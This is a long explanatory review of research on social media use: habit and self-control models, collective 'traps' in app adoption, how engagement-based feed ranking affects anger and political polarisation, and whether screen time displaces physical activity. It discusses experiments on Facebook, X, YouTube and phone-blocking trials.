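The limits removed 22 minutes of use a day, but Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes, or 31% of use. The difference comes from habit. In their model, a person carries a stock of past use, s, from one three-week period to the next:

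sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is her use in period t, and ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) is the share of past use that carries over. A larger stock makes each further minute more appealing. She values her use at u(x, s) when she plans ahead, but when the moment comes she acts as if it were worth u(x, s) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is zero, she does what she planned.

The researchers assume that the limits removed temptation entirely, so they treat 22 minutes as the direct effect of temptation (γ). This probably understates the effect, because people who could extend their limits presumably still gave in sometimes. If temptation disappeared for good, people would also lose some of the habit it had built up, and their use would keep falling for a while.

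The bonus results allow a rough check on how much further use would fall. A cut of 56 minutes in one period led to cuts of 19 minutes in the next and 12 in the one after, or about 0.34 and 0.21 minutes for each minute of the original cut. If the later cuts keep shrinking at the same rate, they add up to about 0.92 minutes for each original minute. A permanent cut of 22 minutes would therefore grow to 22 × 1.92, or about 42 minutes. The researchers' full model, which also accounts for how far people anticipate their own habits, gives 48 minutes.

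The 31% depends on the model, because nobody observed people living without temptation. The model assumes, among other things, that demand is linear and that habits fade at a steady rate. Allcott and colleagues report that most alternative assumptions give larger effects. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they treat the plan a person makes in advance as what she really wants. Infante and colleagues object that such plans may also vary with the setting. The limits partly answer this objection, since people kept them for 12 weeks, in good moods and bad.

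Other economists have found that people sometimes accept such restrictions to please the researchers or because they misunderstand the offer. That seems less likely here, since participants had 12 weeks to lose interest, and those who used the limits tended to be the ones who said they wanted to cut down. But the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so a similar feature that users had to find in a settings menu would probably achieve much less.

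Individuals also differ widely from the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. A company would therefore be wrong about many of its users if it assumed that every long session was a lapse, or that none were.

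### What the extra time costs

Cutting back improved people's mood less than the estimate of 48 minutes might suggest. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which could have been chance. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both reduced behaviours associated with addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone or using it mindlessly. The benefits were greater for people who had wanted to cut down.

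In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues also estimate that lost self-control costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks. Excess use of 48 minutes a day adds up to nearly 17 hours in that time, so each excess hour costs the user about 28 cents. The figure is low partly because much of the excess use is only slightly worse than the alternative, as when someone who meant to stop after an hour stops after 65 minutes.

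Across 254 million American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If both figures are roughly right, most of the apparent conflict between price and regret disappears. Like the user in the model of the moreish feed, people can use social media more than they want to and still be better off with it than without it.

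That comparison may make today's platforms look better than they are. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most of them, and the participants were adults with an average age of 34. A weakness of the surplus estimates is that they usually come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

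A student may stay on Instagram because her friends make their weekend plans there, but she might be glad to leave if they all did. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with more than 1,000 students at American colleges, asking some about TikTok and others about Instagram.

They first asked each student how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they used a procedure that draws a price at random after the student names her minimum. She deactivates and receives that price only if it is at least as high as her minimum. If she overstates her minimum, she may miss a deal she would have liked, and if she understates it, she may get one she regrets.

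Next, the researchers asked how much a student would need to be paid to leave Facebook if all the participating students at her university were being paid to leave as well. Finally, they asked whether she would want everyone, including herself, to deactivate, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for that to happen. They told students, truthfully, that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students.

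| Average answers for a four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants to leave if the other participants leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left | 64% | 48% |

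The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave the app but would also have paid $28 for it to disappear from campus. These answers are consistent because they depend on different comparisons. She keeps her account as long as she is better off using the app with her friends than being the only one of them without it. But she wants the app to exist only if she is better off when they all use it than when nobody does.

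For TikTok, the averages give a − b = 59 and a − c = −28, so b − c = −87. Being the one student without TikTok is about $87 worse than being on a campus where no one has it. For Instagram, the gap is $57. Non-users' answers measure the same gap separately and give somewhat lower figures, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The difference makes sense if people who mind being left out are more likely to join.

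Economists usually treat b and c as equal because they assume a product doesn't affect people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that earlier estimates of the value of social media, including large ones by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, either rely on this assumption or take other people's use as given. The assumption is reasonable for a product like a toaster, but for an app that classmates use to make plans, it leads economists to count the harm of being left out as a benefit of joining.

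A company can learn from its logs that a student who opens Instagram every day prefers being on it to being the only one off it. But she may still wish that nobody had it, even if she has self-control and misjudges nothing. The company could even increase her use by making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by embarrassing people who don't have one.

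The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students were simply expressing a dislike of big technology companies, or of friends who stare at their phones. The value that students placed on the existence of map apps stayed large and positive. On average, students gave the mass deactivation of Instagram about a 45% chance of going ahead, and those who thought it more likely were even keener to get rid of the app, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result. The published paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that the value is positive by the standard measure but negative once the harm to non-users is counted.

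College students are an unusual group, though, and few adults live as close to the people they follow. The result also seems to conflict with the Facebook experiment. If leaving alone makes people much worse off, those who left alone in 2018 should have felt worse, but on average they felt slightly better. Facebook may matter less to an adult's social life than TikTok or Instagram does to a student's. Or students may overestimate how left out they would feel, which Bursztyn and colleagues accept as a possibility. In their survey, fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they would rather see disappear, and that fear can keep people on an app even if they would not miss out by leaving.

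A month without the app might be enough to free some students if they are wrong about this, but if they are right, they need to leave together. A parents' group called Wait Until 8th works on that principle. Parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed. Collective use can also make individual lapses more harmful. As the 2026 brief points out, someone who scrolls longer than she meant to may draw her friends into using the app more, and the 31% estimate leaves this out.

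Deactivating a Facebook account removes the ranked feed, group chats, event invitations and family photos all at once, so an improvement in someone's mood after she leaves doesn't show that the ranking was at fault. Asking for a lot of money to leave doesn't show that she likes what the ranking selects either, because she may want $100 just to give up the group chats.

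## Engagement ranking and political polarisation

To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to leave people's accounts open and study which posts the feed puts first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind, conducted on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked timelines, while a cover on the screen kept them from reading the tweets early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed, as they would appear in a reverse-chronological feed, which is ordered only by time.

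The researchers needed both lists because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows many angry columnists will see angry tweets however the tweets are ranked. Earlier researchers had found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but they couldn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' own choices. Comparing two lists for the same person comes closer to isolating the ranking's effect. That spring, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it.

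Participants read the tweets in shuffled order. After each one, they judged the author's mood and their own, and said whether they wanted to see other tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how far it leaned to one side and whether its author was hostile to the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

| Ranked timeline compared with the newest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets only |
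|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The ranked timeline also contained more partisan tweets (+0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the out-group, meaning the political side opposed to the tweet's author (+0.24 SD). Its tweets left readers feeling worse about their own out-group (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD). Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness, but anger rose most. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms keep the versions of an algorithm that bring users back.

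Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Behaviour and stated preference therefore conflict for political tweets, but they agree for tweets as a whole, since readers slightly preferred the ones the algorithm picked. The audit gives little support to the idea that engagement is a bad guide to what people want to read in general, and more support to the narrower idea that it is a bad guide to which political tweets they want to read.

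These effects are modest, and participants were reading Twitter in an unusual way. Few people stop after each tweet to report how they feel about Republicans, and someone who has just read an insult may guess why they are being asked. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Readers may have misjudged the tweeters' moods, but this is less of a concern because the pattern was similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

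### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent. Then they took the ten highest-scoring tweets from her pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

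Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. A Democrat's simulated feed had many fewer Republican attacks on Democrats than Twitter's feed, but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how their tweets made people feel about each side.

It is unclear how much people lose by seeing less of the other side, since polarisation fell in some field experiments that showed people more of it and rose in others. The small pool of tweets may also exaggerate the problem. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have included few civil posts by opponents, which readers might have welcomed. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with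 posts from the reader's own side. A company that ranks by survey answers would therefore still have to decide which posts to rank higher when users are indifferent.

The lopsided result also fits poorly with a popular explanation of why engagement misleads. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan and colleagues argue that people are more biased when they act quickly and automatically, so an algorithm that learns from quick reactions will copy those biases. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of that study, ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. On Twitter, with groups defined by politics, ranking by stated preference showed people more from their own group.

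Both results could be right, because asking people to reflect can remove biases they reject but may strengthen those they endorse. A person who notices that she has been favouring her own race may be ashamed of it and answer the survey differently, but she may see nothing wrong with favouring her own party. Milli and colleagues similarly suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate.

### Selection, reaction and lasting change

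People who blame feeds for polarisation often make three claims at once: that ranking selects divisive posts, that these posts immediately change readers' feelings, and that readers' attitudes shift lastingly as a result. The Twitter audit is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second. It doesn't show whether readers' political attitudes were any different a week later, since a post can anger someone without changing their long-held opinion of a party.

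*Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviews 60 studies of recommender systems published between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that there is more evidence, and more direct evidence, about what people see than about whether it polarises them.

To test for lasting change, researchers have to alter people's feeds for a while and then ask them about politics when they aren't looking at the posts. They usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55. Some researchers report the gap and others only the rating of the other party, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

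### Switching the ranking off

The most direct way to test the effect of engagement ranking is to remove it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they gave a random sample of consenting users reverse-chronological feeds for up to three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

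This is good evidence that replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one for three months had little effect on the politics of people who already used these platforms. It is weaker evidence that hostile posts are harmless, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects of less incivility and more untrustworthy news may offset each other. Other experiments with Meta reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and they also left political attitudes unchanged.

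Kalra's experiment in India, which gave 2 million users a random feed and left 6 million on the usual one, also measured political exposure and attitudes. Kalra concentrated on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a Google tool called Perspective scored as abusive. Many of them attacked India's Muslim minority. Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer of these posts in a month and shared 20% fewer, but they were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the groups, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points or more.

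Kalra concludes that people's tastes drive what they do online and that changing their feed hardly alters those tastes. The sharing results support this. The null result on attitudes is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests, because users on the ordinary feed saw only about 19 toxic posts a month, so a 27% cut removed about five. Few theories of radicalisation predict that such a small change would make a measurable difference. Even the group with the most toxic feeds only went from 38 posts to about 19, and many of them moved to other apps, where they may have found the same material.

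Random feeds also exposed some people to more abuse, because the engagement algorithm had been filtering some of it out for them. Among users who had previously seen the least toxic content, those with a random feed saw about 13 toxic posts a month, compared with ten for similar users with the ranked feed.

### Switching it on

Researchers may also learn little about an algorithm's effects by removing it if people have already used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by moving some users onto the algorithm and others off it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 American users who completed the study, about three-quarters started on the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them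 to keep it for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked one became more engaged with X (+0.14 SD) and more conservative on current issues (+0.12 SD on an index of all the policy and news questions). They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

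Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and more conservative posts, while news organisations' share of the feed fell from about 27% to 11%. New users of the ranked feed started to follow conservative activists, and those follows remain when a user leaves the ranked feed. The researchers found that if these users went back to a chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of the posts they saw would be nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

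This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. Their participants had used a ranked feed for years and still followed the accounts they had found there. In the Twitter audit, the algorithm may also have already influenced whom people followed, and so partly determined the "newest tweets" they saw, a limit that Milli and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison could then understate the ranking's total influence.

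The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the users themselves. People who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on hard news than the rest. Adjusting for such traits didn't change the results, but people who choose to switch off an algorithm may differ in ways that surveys don't record. The experiment also tested X's algorithm as it stood in 2023, with whatever choices the company had built into it, so it can't show how much of the conservative tilt came from predicting engagement.

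Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty. A University of St.Gallen summary of the research suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. So a null result on affective polarisation doesn't rule out political influence. The shift in opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, so the two sides may have moved apart on some issues without liking each other any less. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference between the groups.

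### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Much of the public worry about radicalisation has concerned YouTube, which is often said to lead viewers from each video to a more extreme one. Researchers outside the company can't change its recommendations, so for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

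In the first three studies, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. Some participants saw balanced menus, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others saw slanted menus, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from either side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

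Conservatives who got the slanted menu chose a 12-point smaller share of liberal videos, about the drop that random picking would produce, since the menu had fewer liberal videos. Liberals shifted only 6 points towards their own side. In all these groups, the share of videos people watched from their own side was 4 to 5 points higher than random picking would produce, which suggests a mild preference.

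Participants' opinions barely moved. Liu and colleagues scored attitudes to each policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most of the differences between the two menus were too small to distinguish from zero. Two exceptions came in the third experiment, where the slanted menu made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moved moderates who started with a conservative video by 0.05 points. Each of the first three experiments could reliably detect an effect of between 0.02 and 0.04 points, so the researchers would probably have detected a large shift.

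The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by giving participants no choice of videos. They watched a fixed series that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no more effect on their views than the constant one. In the real recommendations that the researchers collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones, which also doesn't fit the rabbit hole idea well.

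In the third experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted menu. In the first, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with the slanted menu. Liu and colleagues think this may be because the "moderates" in their samples still leaned liberal. A company that measured only viewing time would learn which slant to show to which users, whether or not the videos changed anyone's mind.

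Twenty-three minutes of viewing is more than most persuasion experiments include, but too little to show much about someone who watches every night for two years. The recommendations also didn't use each participant's own viewing history, which could make the slant stronger on the real site. The experiments make it hard to believe that YouTube quickly radicalises its typical viewer, but they don't rule out slow effects or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

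### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed reorders all posts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hostile ones. Researchers can now use language models to identify hostile posts and move only those. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) laid the groundwork in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, which turned survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a score that an algorithm can use to rank posts.

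*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on real X feeds in the summer of 2024. *Science* published it the following year. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. Their browser extension then rearranged participants' feeds as the pages loaded.

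The study ran for ten days, with the first three as a baseline. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them and left the other half's feeds unchanged. In a second experiment with 529 people, it added a few hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. A day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did.

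Both effects are small and imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The result is more convincing because two separate experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation, but that comparison reflects how slowly polarisation has risen as much as the size of the effect. Nobody checked whether the warmth lasted beyond the following day.

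Short surveys inside the feed showed that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and less sad, by nearly 4. Adding hostile posts had the opposite effect. When the researchers asked at the end about emotions over the whole week, they found no significant difference, so the changes people felt while scrolling apparently didn't affect how they remembered the week.

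Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and they conclude that platforms could probably reduce hostile content without losing much engagement. The data are too noisy to settle this. In the experiment that added hostile posts, people reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. A doubling would matter to a company, but the sample of 529 people was evidently too small to tell whether it was real.

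### Five alternative rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addressed the questions of duration and cost with a much larger experiment. Teams of researchers proposed new ranking algorithms, and a panel of judges assessed them. The organisers tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what most participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their feeds unchanged.

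Two of the rankers reordered existing posts. One promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning. The other did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with political posts that both sides would probably find valuable. The fifth added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

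Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people warmed to the other party and partly because they cooled towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party, and the new effect on that measure must be smaller than 1.5 degrees. It is also debatable whether a Democrat who now likes Democrats a little less is better off or a better citizen.

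The result needs some caution because the researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance. Even if none of the rankers had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% threshold. The estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, which gives the result some support, but they aren't independent because the rankers share a control group. Only the ranker that demoted outrage (−0.042 SD) and the one that added news (−0.044 SD) had clear effects individually.

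The effect on daily time spent was a decrease of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but an increase of 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranking had already held attention as well as possible, an outside team should not have been able to increase time spent by promoting civil posts. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already reached the point where any gain for society hurts its business.

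The rankers slightly worsened an index of users' experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mostly because of those that added news and challenged stereotypes. The researchers suggest that people find bad news and challenges to their assumptions unpleasant, and that these rankers may have displaced some posts people valued. Measured well-being didn't change. So the news ranker reduced polarisation but made the platforms a little less pleasant to use, and people on X apparently still spent more time there. A designer who wants less polarisation would choose a different feed from one who wants happier users, and time spent wouldn't identify the right feed for either goal.

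### Why the results differ

| Study | Claim it mainly tests | What changed, and for how long | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Selection and immediate reaction | Nothing; compared two lists of tweets | More hostile tweets; worse feelings about the other side just after reading |
| Guess and colleagues | Lasting change | Ranking off, up to three months | No detectable change |
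| Kalra | Lasting change | Random posts, about a month | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Selection and lasting change | Ranking on or off, seven weeks | Opinions more conservative when switched on; no change in affective polarisation |
| Liu and colleagues | Change just after viewing | Slanted menu, 23 minutes on average | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Immediate reaction and change a day later | Hostile posts moved, one week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
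| Stray and colleagues | Lasting change | Five new rankings, up to six months | Gap about 1.5 degrees smaller |

Some of the disagreement comes from how much hostile or toxic content each experiment removed. In the experiment that demoted hostile posts on X, participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 10.6% of them hostile before the change. The extension removed roughly nine-tenths of the hostile posts, or about 15 a day and more than 100 over the week. The random feed in India removed about five toxic posts in a month. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this wide could by itself explain why only one experiment found an effect.

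Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Average users see less politics than these participants did, so a change in ranking would probably affect them less. In the six-month experiment, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones. The measured effect would therefore be smaller than if the company changed the feed everywhere.

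Duration makes less difference than one might expect. The largest change in warmth came from a one-week experiment and the smallest from one that lasted six months. The two experiments changed different things for different people, so comparing them doesn't show that effects fade, but it is evidence against the idea that small effects always build up over time. Nobody has yet followed people for the years that stories of radicalisation usually involve.

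The choice of outcome matters at least as much. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only how people felt about the two parties, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. If Piccardi and colleagues had asked about emotions only at the end of the week, they would have missed the effect on anger. In the experiments, targeting hostile posts reduced hostility slightly, while switching a whole ranking on or off did not. These results are compatible because a company's engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts but also more of everything else that holds their attention, and in X's case much less news.

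These experiments all miss the effect of ranking on what people write. Suppose a candidate for mayor finds that insulting her opponent brings 1,000 replies and explaining her housing plan brings 100. Researchers then give 1% of her readers a feed that demotes insults. She loses at most about ten replies, so she keeps posting insults, and the other 99% of her readers see the same posts as before. If the platform made the change for everyone, insults might no longer bring her more replies than the housing plan, and she might start talking about housing.

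One can write this as a sum. Let H(own, others) be a reader's average hostility towards the other party, given the ranking she has and the ranking everybody else has. If a platform switches everyone from the old ranking to the new one, the total effect is:

H(new, new) − H(old, old) = [H(new, old) − H(old, old)] + [H(new, new) − H(new, old)]

An experiment that randomises individuals estimates the effect of changing a person's own feed. It can't detect the additional effect of changing everyone else's feed, including changes in what authors write in response, because the treatment and control groups read the same authors. This second effect could be larger than the first, a possibility that Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both raise. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation by more than their experiment did.

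They may be right, but the sign isn't certain. Authors adapt to any rule, including a chronological feed, which rewards whoever posts most often. A ranking that rewards compassion would presumably attract some people who fake it well. To measure the second bracket, a company would have to change the feed for whole communities at once, such as all the users in some cities but not others, and compare what people in each place wrote and thought.

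## Time on screens and time spent sitting

Critics also argue that engagement-based ranking harms people's physical health. In their view, ranking posts by how long people will watch keeps them on the app for longer, which takes time away from moving or sleeping, and the extra sitting damages their health over the years. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. For example, a man who scrolls on the sofa for an extra hour loses no exercise if he would otherwise have watched television there.

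Randomised experiments support the claim that ranking increases use. People spent less time on platforms with chronological or random feeds, although some switched to other apps. None of the ranking experiments described so far measured how much people sat or moved. To test whether a ranking algorithm affects sitting, researchers would have to vary the ranking and give users activity trackers.

The evidence that sitting damages health comes mostly from studies that follow people for years, because researchers can't randomly assign thousands of adults to sit for a decade. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (2026), for example, cites a study of daily steps and dementia among 78,430 adults in the UK. Researchers can adjust such results for age and known illnesses, but early dementia may reduce how much people walk long before a doctor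 diagnoses it. Trials that restrict screen use can test an intermediate step in the argument, whether people then move or sleep more.

### What a session log leaves out

Sedentary behaviour is waking time spent sitting or lying down while using very little energy. The cheapest way to measure it is to ask people, but few keep count of the hours they sit. They are not much better at reporting their phone use. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* calls such reports "notoriously unreliable".

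Researchers can instead use an accelerometer, a small sensor that records movement. When worn on the thigh, it can distinguish sitting from standing, because the thigh is roughly level when a person sits and upright when they stand. A wrist tracker mostly counts steps, so researchers have to decide how few steps count as sitting. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of a walking app that treated people as sedentary if they had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. That rule would also classify a cashier as sedentary if she had stood at her till the whole time.

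A session log contains none of this. It may show that someone had a video open from 8:10 to 8:50, but he could have been lying on a sofa, standing on a train or running on a treadmill. Nor does it show what he would have done otherwise, which matters as much here as the outside option W does in the model of the user who stays too long. Let s be the share of extra screen time that a person spends sitting, and d the share of the displaced time that she would also have spent sitting. Then:

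extra sitting = extra screen time × (s − d)

Suppose people sit for 90% of their screen time (s = 0.9). An extra hour of screen time adds 48 minutes of sitting if it replaces a game in the garden, where they might sit for 10% of the time (d = 0.1), but none if it replaces television, where d might also be 0.9. These figures are invented, and the company couldn't get the real ones from its log, which records only screen time.

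### Families who gave up their screens

In *Effects of Limiting Recreational Screen Media Use on Physical Activity and Sleep*, Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022) tested whether screen time displaces physical activity in 89 Danish families, with 181 children and 164 adults. They randomly assigned 45 of the families to limit recreational screen use to three hours a week per person for two weeks, while the others carried on as usual. They assigned whole families because a child would find it hard to give up television while her brother was watching it. Participants wore accelerometers on the thigh and waist.

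In the first group, 97% of the children kept to the limit. Their non-sedentary leisure time rose by about 45 minutes a day, while the other children's hardly changed (estimated difference 45.8 minutes, 95% confidence interval 27.9 to 63.6). So for these children, screens had been displacing a good deal of movement. Recordings of brain activity during sleep showed no significant difference between the groups.

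The adults did not become more active. In a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2022), Anders Grøntved, one of the researchers, suggests that adults may be less spontaneous than children. To join the trial, one parent in each family had to report more than 2.4 hours of recreational screen use a day, so keeping to the limit would have freed at least two hours a day. If the parents spent those hours reading and talking at the table, they would have sat about as much as before, and d would be close to s in the formula above.

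Sensors measured the children's activity, so wishful answers can't explain the result, but parents who knew they were in a trial may have sent their children outside more. The families also gave up television, games and phones together, so the result doesn't show the effect of making a video feed less absorbing. "Non-sedentary" time includes standing and walking around the house as well as sport. Two weeks is also too short to show any health benefit.

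Other trials have been less encouraging. *The Overflow Effects of Movement Behaviour Change Interventions for Children and Adolescents* reviews eight trials that tried to reduce children's screen time and also measured physical activity. Six found no difference in activity, and two found an increase. Minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity, such as brisk walking or running, did not change significantly in the three trials that measured them, nor did sleep in the three trials that measured it.

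EBSCO's *[Public Health] Crisis Averted*, a commentary for clinicians, points out that earlier trials that found no effect on activity had low compliance. This could explain much of the disagreement, because a trial can't measure the effect of cutting screen time if families barely cut it. But low compliance also matters to a parent or a health minister, because a rule that families ignore won't get children moving, even if following it would.

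### Two weeks without mobile internet

People carry their phones everywhere, so phones may displace different activities than a living-room television does. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started immediately, and the others were the comparison group for two weeks before starting their block.

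Average phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then went back up to 265 two weeks after the block ended. These figures come from only 92 of the 242 people in that group, because the rest did not upload all three required screenshots. Only 119 people, about a quarter of those who had agreed, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, which was the researchers' standard for compliance.

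An index of well-being, combining life satisfaction with positive and negative feelings, rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale. The comparison group's score rose from 4.45 to 4.54 over the same two weeks, so the block seems to have added about 0.31 points. Castelo and colleagues report an effect of 0.46, but they divide by the standard deviation (SD) of people's changes. Dividing the 0.31 points by the SD of people's scores, which is about 1.2 points based on the published standard errors, gives roughly 0.25 SD. That is still much larger than the 0.05 to 0.09 SD in the trials that paid people to leave Facebook.

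Participants also did better on a computer test of sustained attention, which is harder to influence by hoping for a good result. But 83% had said beforehand that they were motivated to reduce their phone use, and all of them knew the study was about smartphones and well-being. The main analysis covers only people who completed every survey, and they started with better mental health than those who dropped out. A typical phone owner would therefore probably gain less than a quarter of an SD.

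The evidence is weak for the researchers' claim that participants exercised more. The researchers asked participants whether they had spent more or less time than usual on ten activities, on a scale from 1 ("a lot less") to 5 ("a lot more"). They then averaged the scores for exercise, socialising in person, being in nature, hobbies and reading books into a measure called "time in the offline world", which rose from 2.75 to 3.36. Participants could raise this score by spending more time sitting and reading, and none wore an accelerometer to measure their movement.

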